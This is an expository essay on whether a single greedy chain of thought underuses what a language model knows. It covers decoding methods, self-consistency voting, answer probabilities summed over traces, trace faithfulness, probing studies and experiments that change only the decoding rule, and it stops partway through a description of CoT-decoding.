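# Does a single greedy chain of thought underuse what a language model knows?

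## The claim and the terms it depends on

Large language models usually answer a hard question by first writing out some reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A model can write many different traces for the same question, and they do not all reach the same answer. Researchers disagree about how much a single trace reveals about what the model knows or how it arrived at its answer.

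*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tests PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on a question about a 60-mile bicycle trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out how far he rides between the stops. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it ignored the second stop, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In two other attempts, with words chosen partly at random, it reached the correct answer, 25. One attempt subtracted both distances at once (60 − 20 − 15), and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

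The example alone isn't enough to show that PaLM knew the answer was 25 but didn't reach it in the single chain, though that is the obvious reading and may be right. Wang and colleagues picked those two chains because they were right, so they don't show how many of PaLM's other attempts ended in 25. It is also far from clear what "knew" means here.

### How a model picks its words

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A separate rule, the decoding method, then picks one token to add to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can start to differ at any token.

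A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model gives each token *i* a raw score *z*, and the temperature *T* divides the scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1, tokens are sampled with the model's probabilities. Lowering *T* makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and as *T* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Developers often exclude unlikely tokens as well. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For PaLM, Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and kept the top 40 tokens.

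The bicycle chains show how much can depend on one token. The greedy chain and one of the sampled chains both contain "60 − 20", but the greedy chain continues with an equals sign and the sampled chain with another minus sign. Suppose, for illustration, that the equals sign had a probability of 0.6 at that point and the minus sign 0.4. Greedy decoding would write the equals sign on every run, and 40 would follow. Sampling would write the minus sign in 40% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in about 36% at 0.7. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but this doesn't guarantee the best chain.

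Prompting models to write such chains dates from January 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight examples with written-out reasoning before each maths question, and large models imitated the format. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) points to a forerunner, the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write down intermediate computations, mainly for programs. Wei and colleagues decoded greedily, as most people did on questions with one fixed answer, where variety seemed to have no use. The single greedy chain thus became the baseline for later work, including self-consistency, the method for which Wang and colleagues used the bicycle question. Self-consistency samples several chains (40 in their main experiments), ignores differences in reasoning, and returns the most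 common answer.

### Three claims that people run together

From results of this kind people draw three conclusions, often in one breath:

1. Combining many chains gives better answers than one greedy chain.
2. The model knows things that a single chain does not show.
3. The visible trace does not reflect the computation behind the answer.

The claim about better answers is easy to check by counting correct answers against an answer key. Wang and colleagues found that voting improved results across arithmetic and commonsense tests in all four models they tried. But their explanation for the gains doesn't involve hidden knowledge. They suppose that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. If so, voting helps for the same reason as averaging several readings from an imprecise instrument, and it would help even if a single run left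 no knowledge unused.

The claim about knowledge needs a definition of knowledge before anyone can test it.

The claim about the trace concerns a single run. A trace is faithful if it reports the factors and steps that produced the answer in that run. The greedy bicycle chain takes 20 from 60, stops there and gives 40. That may well be an accurate account of how the model reached 40, in which case the trace is faithful even though the answer is wrong. A correct answer can also come with an unfaithful trace. Asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM correctly answered no in a sampled chain, citing two population figures that Wang and colleagues concede are not exactly right. Whether those figures influenced the answer is unknown. The existence of a better chain therefore doesn't show whether a given chain is faithful, and the third claim needs its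 own experiments.

Wei and colleagues called the chain "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how it might have reached an answer, but said that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question. They also read 50 chains that had led LaMDA, another Google model, to correct answers, and found the reasoning sound in all but two. This is good evidence that the chains were valid arguments, but a valid argument can still misrepresent how its conclusion was reached. A written proof, for example, may present its steps in a tidier order than the one in which they were found.

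### Four tests of what a model knows

Researchers use at least four tests of whether a model knows an answer, and a model can pass one and fail another:

- The model gives the answer by default, in the one reply that a user would ordinarily get.
- The model gives the answer in at least one of many samples. The share of questions that pass this test with k samples is the model's coverage, or pass@k.
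- The model ranks the answer above wrong ones when researchers score a list of candidates, for instance by the probability it assigns to each.
- A probe can read the answer from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that pass between its layers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train for this purpose.

Users care about the default reply, but it is an unreliable test of what a model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, note that the reply can change with the phrasing of the question or the decoding method, and that step-by-step decoding can produce a wrong answer even when the model assigns a higher probability to a right one. A correct reply doesn't prove knowledge either, because a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City" as answers.

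Requiring only one correct answer in many samples errs in the other direction, because it can count lucky guesses as knowledge. On a question with two possible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. A correct answer is much stronger evidence when there are a huge number of possible answers, as with the name of someone's spouse, but even then most people wouldn't say a model knows the answer if it gets it right by luck once in a thousand tries.

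Ranking candidate answers tests knowledge without depending on what the model happens to generate. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge this way, and they call it hidden when scores from the hidden states rank answers better than any score from the output probabilities. They found cases where a probe ranked the right answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. But ranking requires someone to supply the candidates, and a person who picks "Paris" from a list of cities may recognise the answer without being able to name it unprompted. A probe's success also shows only that the information is present in the hidden states, and the model may not use it when it writes a reply.

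Anyone who says that greedy decoding hides what a model knows should therefore specify which of these they mean. The claim that a model fails with greedy decoding but succeeds in some sample is modest and often true. It is much bolder to claim that a probe can find the answer even though the model fails in every sample.

### Stored facts and worked-out answers

All four tests are simpler to apply to facts than to problems. PaLM had to work out the answer "25" to the problem about Henry rather than recall it, so its weights held at most the ability to do so. A second chain that arrives at 25 may have computed the number as it went, in which case the first chain left nothing unused except a better route to the answer.

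*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) includes a question that requires both a stored fact and an inference. Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 Large, a later Google model, whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. The greedy reply was odd. They then made the model begin with other likely first tokens and continue greedily from there, and two of the resulting replies gave the year, 1964, and concluded that it was even. The year is a stored fact, from which it is easy to infer evenness once the year is written out. Wang and Zhou conclude that greedy decoding obscures abilities that the model already has. That seems a fair description of this case, as long as "abilities" is not taken to mean "answers". The greedy reply never stated the year, and the model may have held no conclusion about its parity until another path wrote the year down.

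Wei and colleagues tested a version of this distinction in 2022. They reasoned that if a chain helped only by activating relevant knowledge, it might help just as much when it came after the answer. When LaMDA gave the answer first, its accuracy on grade-school maths problems was about the same as with no chain at all. The chain helped only when it came before the answer, as one would expect if the model was using it to work the answer out.

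A reasoning trace can also help a model recall a fact it has stored, which blurs this distinction. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it without reasoning when given the original passage up to the missing name or date. They counted it as known only if the model answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time. The questions varied the wording and also reversed the fact, because a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but not which band played its first gig there. The leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without a trace. With a trace, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

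For those facts, it is close to literally true that the model knew the answer and its direct answer did not show it. Calderon and colleagues have a separate category for facts that a model did not appear to have encoded but got right with a trace. The model may have inferred the answer from other facts or made an educated guess, or the encoding test may have missed something.

It is unclear why a reasoning trace should help with plain recall, which has no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that part of the benefit remains when meaningless filler replaces the reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats recall as a different kind of task from mathematics, and counts a trace as right if it brings up the fact, even if the trace is not a deduction or makes no sense to a human reader.

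The effects also differ in size, and a long trace evidently helps much more when a task requires computation. According to figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its V4-Pro model in 2026, going from no trace to the longest traces raised accuracy from 45.0% to 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, and from 31.7% to 95.2% on problems from a February 2026 mathematics tournament.

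### How the question stands in 2026

The models in the 2022 experiments wrote chains because a prompt showed them how. Developers now train reasoning models to write long traces, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs with good final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure, in which the model samples a group of outputs for each question, each with its own chain, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

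Greedy decoding works poorly for these models. Guo and colleagues found that it caused more repetition and made results vary a good deal between versions of the model, so they evaluated at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged over 4 to 64 responses per question. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that models with long traces generally do better with sampling. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, warns in the Qwen3 documentation, "DO NOT use greedy decoding" when the model is reasoning, because performance can drop and the text can repeat endlessly.

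*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains that each repetition of a sentence makes another more probable, so a method that always takes the most probable token cannot escape the loop. A model that answers incorrectly because it got stuck in a loop has failed differently from PaLM on the bicycle question, and an improvement from sampling may come more from escaping loops than from uncovering hidden knowledge. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, reports that sampling raised accuracy and attributes the gain mainly to reduced repetition.

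The explicit warning has since disappeared from at least one prominent model card. Qwen's August 2026 card for Qwen3.8-27B recommends a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning, with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. DeepSeek recommends 1.0 for both temperature and top-p with V4, which means sampling from the model's own probabilities without adjustment. For the August version, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* guide repeats DeepSeek's advice to lower top-p to 0.95 when the model works as an agent. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* guide also gives a default temperature of 1.0 for that model, which cannot answer without a reasoning trace. The developers of these models don't expect anyone to run them with greedy decoding, though their recommendations don't prove that it would still fail on the newest models.

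How much of the trace users can read also varies. Qwen3.8 writes its full trace between two markers before the answer. Some commercial products show only a summary, which can leave out or smooth over parts of the trace. A summary is therefore even less direct evidence of the model's computation than the trace is.

The 2022 comparison between a greedy chain and a vote has therefore lost much of its practical interest. A user in 2026 typically sees one sampled trace, so the practical question is now how that trace relates to the others the model might have written. The model's answer distribution assigns each final answer the total probability of the traces that lead to it. Suppose that, for the problem about Henry's trip, traces ending in 25 had 70% of the probability and traces ending in 40 had 30%. Nearly one user in three would then see a trace ending in 40, which would be a genuine sample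 from the model but a bad guide to its most common answer.

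## What probability theory and logic allow us to infer

Let *q* be the question, *r* a reasoning trace and *a* a final answer. The answer distribution is then a sum over traces:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid q)$$

Each term in the sum is the probability that the model writes trace *r* and then gives answer *a*. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, build a decoding method on this sum. They point out that one completion contains only one trace, so it doesn't show how much support an answer gets from the others.

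There are too many possible traces to list. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the number of possible texts of a hundred tokens at roughly $10^{470}$. We can sample traces instead. If a program draws each token from the model's own probabilities, at a temperature of 1 and with no tokens excluded, it produces each whole text with exactly the probability the model assigns to that text. The share of sampled chains that end in 25 therefore estimates P(25 | *q*), and more samples make the estimate more precise.

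Greedy decoding has no such property, and it guarantees neither the likeliest text nor the likeliest answer.

### The likeliest step, text and answer

The following probabilities are invented. Suppose that a model can start on the problem about Henry's bicycle trip in three ways, A, B and C, and that each opening can lead to two answers:

| Opening step | Answer that follows | Probability of the whole text |
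|---|---|---|
| A (0.40) | 40 (0.9) | 0.36 |
| A (0.40) | 25 (0.1) | 0.04 |
| B (0.35) | 25 (0.8) | 0.28 |
| B (0.35) | 40 (0.2) | 0.07 |
| C (0.25) | 25 (0.8) | 0.20 |
| C (0.25) | 18 (0.2) | 0.05 |

Greedy decoding starts with A, the most probable of the three at 0.40, and goes on to 40. But the most probable answer overall is 25, with a total probability of 0.04 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.52, compared with 0.36 + 0.07 = 0.43 for 40 and 0.05 for 18. Greedy decoding misses 25 because B and C are each less probable than A at the first step, and the method doesn't add the probabilities of paths that lead to the same answer.

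In this example the greedy chain is at least the most probable full text, at 0.36, but greedy decoding doesn't guarantee even this. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a four-token example in which greedy search finds a sequence with probability 0.048 and misses a more probable one that has the same first token but a less likely second token.

The greedy answer, the answer in the most probable text, and the most probable answer can all differ. Suppose openings A, B and C still have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, but A now leads to 40 with probability 0.6 and to 25 with 0.4, B leads to 18 with 0.9 and to 25 with 0.1, and C always leads to 25. Greedy decoding still gives 40, in a text with probability 0.24. The most probable text now goes through B to 18, with probability 0.315. The most probable answer is 25, with a total probability of 0.445 across the three openings.

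A better search for the most probable text would not necessarily improve on greedy decoding, because the most probable text can be strange. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, although it would almost never occur. The most likely number of heads is 51, because so many different sequences contain 51 heads. The same survey mentions that in machine translation, an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty text.

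Whether to choose the most probable text or the most probable answer depends on what counts as success. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) treats self-consistency as a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that picks the output that agrees best, on average, with the other outputs the model might produce. This method picks the most probable text if outputs agree only when they match word for word, and the most probable answer if they agree whenever they have the same final answer. For a maths problem with one correct number, agreement on the final answer is what matters.

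### What a vote amplifies

With enough samples, self-consistency returns the model's most probable answer, which is 25 in the example with the three openings. If 25 is correct, voting raises the chance of a right answer from 52% for a single sample to almost 100%.

The arithmetic is easiest with two possible answers and five votes. If each chain has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is right with probability

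$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.683$$

The terms cover three, four and five correct votes, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which chains are correct. If each chain has a 0.4 chance of being right, the majority is right with probability 0.317, so voting lowers accuracy. With 101 votes, the probability of a correct majority is about 0.98 if each chain has a 0.6 chance of being right and about 0.02 if each has a 0.4 chance.

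When there are more than two options, an answer can win the vote without a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that a correct answer with only 20% of the probability can still win if the wrong answers are all different. The worst case is two possible answers, because then every wrong response gives the same answer.

Suppose that 40 were the correct answer, with every probability in the table unchanged. Greedy decoding would get the question right, a single sample would get it right 43% of the time, and a large vote would almost always get it wrong. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, define the truth margin as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Here it changes from +0.09 to −0.09. Further samples from the same model come from the same distribution, so they make the leading answer more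 likely to win the vote but can't change the margin's sign. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is likelier than the right one, the chance that the vote is right goes to zero as the number of votes grows. Wrong answers are sometimes likelier on real questions too, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers coincide more often.

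The arithmetic alone can't show that 25 reflects knowledge and 40 is a mistake; that requires getting the correct answer from another source. A peak of 0.52 might come from a sound ability that the greedy chain missed, or from a misreading that many chains share. Aboulalaâ argues more generally that training rewards a model for giving high probability to text like its training data, and that no term in the training objective refers to whether a statement is true.

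Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the two problems neatly. They treat the share of votes for an answer as a measure of confidence that ought to be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they split its expected squared error into two parts:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p - c)^2$$

Here *p* is the answer's true probability under the model, *n* is the number of chains, and *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For the answer 25 and forty chains, the first part is 0.006, and the second is 0.23 if 25 is correct and 0.27 if it is wrong. Sampling more chains reduces only the first part.

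Even finding the peak can take many samples when two answers are close. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote among *K* chains returns the likeliest answer with a probability of at least

$$1 - (m-1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

where *m* is the number of possible answers and γ is the lead of the likeliest over the next. With three answers and a lead of 0.09, the formula needs 911 chains to guarantee 95%. This is a cautious bound. A rule of thumb in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), four divided by the square of the lead, gives about 490. With forty chains, the number that Wang and colleagues used, the vote in this example would return 25 only about 70% of the time. When a vote of that size favours one answer narrowly, it is weak evidence even about what the model would most often say.

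### Why chains should not be weighted by their own probability

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of the chains that lead to it. When we estimate this sum by sampling chains from the model, each sampled chain should count equally. Likely chains already turn up more often, so weighting each one by its probability would count that probability twice.

Suppose that each sampled chain adds its own probability to the score of its answer, instead of one vote. The model writes trace *r* and answer *a* with probability P(*r*, *a* | *q*), and when it does, the score goes up by P(*r*, *a* | *q*). On average, then, one sample adds

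$$\sum_r P(r,a \mid q) \times P(r,a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r,a \mid q)^2$$

to the score for *a*. With plain voting the second factor is 1, and the sum is P(*a* | *q*), as it should be.

The difference can change which answer wins. In the example with the three openings, the sum of squares is 0.36² + 0.07² = 0.1345 for 40 and 0.04² + 0.28² + 0.20² = 0.12 for 25. The weighted vote therefore picks 40, although 25 is more likely, because squaring favours an answer with one dominant text over one with several moderately likely texts.

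Arzhantsev and colleagues object to "power sampling" for a similar reason. This method raises the probability of each whole text to some power and samples from the result. With a power of 2, each answer's probability is this sum of squares, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. They propose first adding up the probabilities of the traces that lead to each answer, then raising that total to the power. In the example, this gives 25 a probability of 59% and 40 a probability of 40%.

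Wang and colleagues tried both kinds of voting with PaLM-540B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the vote weighted by raw probability scored 59.9% and the plain vote 74.4%. Besides the double counting, weighting by raw probability lets one short chain outweigh many long ones, because probability shrinks with every token. Adjusting the weights for length raised the score to 74.1%, but the adjusted weights were nearly equal, so this was almost a plain vote. Wang and colleagues took the near-equality as a sign that the model couldn't distinguish its correct solutions from its incorrect ones very well.

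One legitimate way to use the probabilities, used by Zhou and colleagues, is to count the probability of each distinct trace once, however often it is sampled. With the six texts in the table, this gives the exact answer distribution once all six have appeared. It helps much less with long traces, because two samples are rarely identical. If no trace repeats, the total is the same as in the weighted vote.

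Weights are also appropriate when the samples come from a distribution other than the one of interest. *HyPER* (2026) gives the standard correction, which weights each trace by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the method that produced it. If the two distributions are the same, every weight is 1 and the result is a plain vote.

Temperature changes the answer distribution. If each step in the example is a single token, the totals at a temperature of 0.7 are 0.52 for 25 and 0.45 for 40, close to their earlier values. At a temperature of 0.4, 40 becomes the more likely answer, with 0.50 against 0.49. The votes that Wang and colleagues counted therefore estimated PaLM's answer distribution under their own sampling settings. "The model's most likely answer" is incomplete without those settings, even for a fixed model and question.

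### What a greedy trace leaves out when it is faithful

Even a greedy trace that faithfully reports every step behind its answer doesn't show how close the alternatives came. A model that gives opening A a probability of 0.51 and opening B 0.49 produces the same greedy text as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. If the two openings lead to different answers, the first model would give B's answer in about half of its samples, and the second in about one in a hundred.

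Software can record the probabilities as the model writes, but they need careful interpretation. A near-tie between "so" and "therefore" probably has no effect on the answer. Probabilities near the end of a trace can also make the model look more certain than it is, because they are conditional on everything written before them. In the example, the answer 40 has a probability of 0.9 once the model has written A, but only 0.43 over all traces.

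In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the tokens that decide the outcome of a text. At each token of a greedy text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they generated many new continuations from each likely alternative token. For one question, the most common answer in the continuations was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which it abruptly switched to Mia Sara. The greedy text contains that token, but nothing in the text marks it as the place where the answer changed.

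A trace can lose this information and still be faithful. A person who says "I turned left at the fork and reached the lake" has described the walk truthfully, even if they nearly turned right. If a faithful trace also had to report the odds at each step, every trace would fail, because ordinary text never reports them, and the term would no longer separate good reports from bad ones.

### Two imagined models

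If a model does better with more sampled chains, it doesn't follow that its single chain is unfaithful. The usual argument for unfaithfulness is that the model must have known something the single chain didn't show, so the chain can't be an accurate record of what happened. Two imagined models show why this argument fails.

The first model can carry a result from one step to the next only by writing it down. It picks method A, B or C at random with the probabilities given above, writes down its choice, and then works through that method in writing, including any mistakes. Greedy decoding gives 40 and a vote over many samples gives 25, so voting helps if 25 is correct. Every trace is faithful, even when its answer is wrong, because the written steps produced the answer.

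*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method close to this model, called Faithful CoT. A language model translates the question into symbolic steps, and an ordinary program, such as a Python interpreter, computes the answer from them. The written steps therefore determine the answer, but we can't infer from this how the language model came to write those steps rather than others.

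The second imagined model fixes its answer for Henry's trip at 40 before it writes anything. It then makes up a justification, which might be a subtraction on one run and a description of the road on the next. Every trace is unfaithful, because the written steps had no part in producing the answer. But every sample ends in 40, so a vote among a thousand chains gives the same result as one chain.

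*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) has names for similar causal structures. In a "causal chain", the written reasoning fully determines the answer. In a "common cause" structure, the instructions influence both the reasoning and the answer, but neither influences the other. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes the reasoning in a common cause structure as more like an explanation of a hidden belief. Language models don't have to fit either structure, because each new token can depend on both the prompt and everything written so far.

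The first model is faithful but still gains from sampling, so a gain from sampling is not sufficient for unfaithfulness. It is not necessary either, because the second model is unfaithful and does not gain.

The two can also occur together. The second model could be changed so that its opening word alone determines its answer and the reasoning in between has no effect. It would then answer 25 if it starts with "Okay", which has probability 0.6, and 40 if it starts with "First". If 25 is correct, a majority vote among five chains is right with probability 0.683, the same as for a faithful model that answers 25 with probability 0.6. Counting answers can't distinguish these two models, however many samples one takes. An experimenter would have to alter the trace, for instance by changing a step, and check whether the answer changes.

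Given the same question and the same text so far, a network computes the same probabilities each time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. If sampled answers differ, the difference must come from the random draws, so either an earlier token affected the answer or the answer itself was drawn differently. This counts against the second model in its original form, in which no draw could change the answer. But it doesn't show that the stated reasoning changed the answer, because an incidental token such as "Okay" could have done so.

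Measurements on real models fit the view that accuracy and faithfulness are separate. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) found that the two didn't change together when four models voted on 100 maths problems. The faithfulness score was crude, though, because it was based only on whether a model gave a different answer without reasoning.

### Chains the model would have written

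In the greedy run of the invented example, the model assigns a probability of 0.35 to opening B but never writes B, so it never does the arithmetic that would follow. It also doesn't need to compute the figure of 0.52 for the answer 25, which describes what the model would do over many runs. This differs from the picture that gives the inference part of its appeal, in which all the chains are already inside the model and greedy decoding produces only one of them.

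Sampling a chain that reaches 25 runs a new computation. PaLM's two correct chains therefore show that it could work out 25, but not that it had done so in the run that ended in 40.

Wang et al. and Arzhantsev et al. both describe the reasoning trace as a latent variable, a term that can mislead. In statistics, it is a normal name for something one sums over to get a total, and the sum makes sense whether or not anything inside a single run corresponds to the other traces.

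A model might do some work on several routes at once in its hidden states before it commits to one. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested for this by compressing hidden states into short codes and measuring how much information the codes shared. They found that the models kept some information about correct continuations they didn't write, and that the amount depended on the task's difficulty and the model's quality. This qualifies the argument, but keeping some information about a route is much less than following it to an answer.

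*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) explains why even that information is hard to interpret. A probe may recover an unchosen route because the model computed it, but it may also reconstruct the route from traces of the prompt, or by elimination once it can identify the chosen one. Sion's first probe for unchosen routes in small symbolic worlds reached a paired accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. In a later test with tighter controls, the probe was 52.1% accurate, where chance was 50%. Sion doesn't conclude that the model had no representation of the other routes, because a probe's failure is evidence only about what that probe could detect.

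## Experiments that change only the decoding method

A cruder method than probing a model's internals is to keep the weights and questions fixed, change only the rule for picking tokens or combining finished texts, and count the correct answers. Because the weights stay the same, any rise in accuracy can't come from the model learning something new. Much of the belief that greedy decoding underuses what a model knows rests on such results.

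### A vote over forty chains

The classic result is self-consistency, now four years old. Wang and colleagues compared a vote over forty chains, averaged over ten runs, with one greedy chain from the same prompt. On GSM8K, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | One greedy chain | Vote over 40 chains |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-3, older version | 14.6 | 23.4 |
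| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3, newer version | 60.1 | 78.0 |

PaLM's rise from 56.5% to 74.4% is equivalent to repairing about two in five of its mistakes, with no training and no outside help.

Voting did not help two of the models on a test that asked for the last letters of four words after a prompt whose examples used only two words. UL2 scored 0% and LaMDA 8.2% with or without the vote, while the older GPT-3 rose from 7.8% to 10.0% and PaLM from 65.8% to 70.8%. Voting also raised LaMDA's GSM8K score only from 5.0% to 6.5% when the prompt showed bare equations instead of sentences. Wang and colleagues attribute this small gain to the equations being too short to vary much.

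### What produces the gain

Sampling forty chains takes roughly forty times as much computation as sampling one, so perhaps any use of the extra computation would have helped. Beam search also uses extra computation. It keeps several partial texts at each step, extends all of them and retains the most probable, so it usually finds a more probable text than greedy decoding does. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2 scored 23.6% with one beam, which is equivalent to greedy decoding, 19.3% with five beams and 16.1% with ten. A vote over ten sampled chains scored 25.3%. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, beam search made little difference. As the invented probabilities for Henry's trip suggested, finding a more probable text does not necessarily lead to a better answer.

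Ranking by probability uses as many chains as voting does but returns the answer from the most probable chain. This helped the older GPT-3 somewhat, though much less than voting did.

Weighting each chain's vote by its length-adjusted probability made almost no difference to PaLM's score on GSM8K, as the earlier figures showed. Wang and colleagues also tried dividing each answer's total weight by the number of chains that reached it. An answer reached by one chain can then beat an answer reached by thirty if that chain's weight is slightly higher than the average of the thirty. Accuracy fell to 22.1%, far below the greedy baseline. PaLM's probabilities for individual chains therefore added almost no useful information beyond the count of chains reaching each answer. Results for newer models are similar. Althoubi compared plain majority voting with alternatives in 280 combinations of method,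 dataset and model, and none of the alternatives beat it after statistical correction.

Voting over several chains helps less when the chains are too alike. Wang and colleagues shuffled the examples in PaLM's prompt forty times, decoded greedily each time, and took a vote. This scored 59.6%, only three points above a single greedy chain. Using forty different sets of examples did no better, at 58.9%. On AQuA, voting over ten beams scored 21.2%, compared with 25.3% for ten sampled chains, because beam search tends to produce near-copies.

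For UL2, the improvement came from combining chains, not from random sampling finding better chains than greedy decoding. A single sampled chain was less accurate than the greedy chain, scoring 19.7% against 23.6% on AQuA and 9.5% against 10.7% on MultiArith. With five sampled chains, the vote was already more accurate than the greedy chain on both tests, at 24.9% and 11.3%.

UL2's results are weak evidence for this, however. Its 19.7% on AQuA is about what would be expected from guessing, since each question has five options, and the single-chain results varied by 2.5 points from run to run.

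### One sampled chain against one greedy chain

Stronger evidence comes from *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compares greedy decoding with the average of many single samples. Song and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, and drew 128 samples per question on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. All seven of the main models they tested did better with greedy decoding on both. Four of them are shown here, with accuracies in per cent:

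| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, average sample | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, average sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4 | 81.7 | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |

Sampling probably scores lower than greedy decoding because a chain contains a hundred or more tokens, each draw carries a small risk of an odd choice, and one odd choice can spoil a calculation or a program. Smaller models lost more accuracy. For example, Qwen2 with half a billion parameters scored 31.7% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and an average of 14.3% with sampling.

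On AlpacaEval, however, where another model judges replies to fairly simple open-ended requests, six of the seven models did better with sampling than with greedy decoding. Llama-3-8B also did better with sampling on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scoring 50.7% against 47.8%.

One question in the study produced nearly the opposite result to Henry's bicycle trip. Manny pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the lessons end up costing more than $10 per class he attends. The model has to work out how many classes he can miss. Qwen2-7B's greedy chain gave the correct answer, 4, but 89% of the model's 128 sampled chains were wrong.

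Song and colleagues present this as a problem that greedy decoding handles well and sampling gets wrong, but the greedy chain's reasoning is unsound. It divides $60 by ten classes to get $6 per class, then subtracts 6 from the ten classes to get 4. A correct solution divides $60 by the $10 limit to find that he must attend six classes, then subtracts those six from ten. Both divisions happen to give 6, so the greedy chain reaches the right answer through a step that makes no sense. An experiment that only counts correct answers would record this as a success for greedy decoding, but it would be a mistake to treat that success as knowledge that the samples failed to express.

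These were 2024 models writing short chains. The preference for greedy decoding doesn't carry over to reasoning models, which tend to get stuck in loops when decoded greedily. For models of the self-consistency era, however, it is fairly clear that an average sampled chain did worse than the greedy chain on problems with definite answers, and that a vote over many sampled chains did better than both.

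### Branching at the first token

In 2024 Wang and Zhou tried a different change to the decoding, which they call CoT-decoding. They gave the model a bare question, with no worked examples and no request to reason. The method then runs as follows:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens of the reply.
2. Continue greedily from each one to the end. This gives ten replies, and the first is the ordinary greedy reply.
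3. Find the tokens of the final answer in each reply. At each of them, subtract the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, and average these gaps.
4. Return the reply with the largest average gap.

The score for reply *k* is

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{t \in A_k}\left[p(x_t^1 \mid x_{<t}) - p(x_t^2 \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $A_k$ is the set of positions that the answer's tokens occupy, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before position *t*, and $x_t^1$ and $x_t^2$ are the two most probable tokens there. A score near 1 means that the model had almost no doubt about the answer once it had written the text before it.

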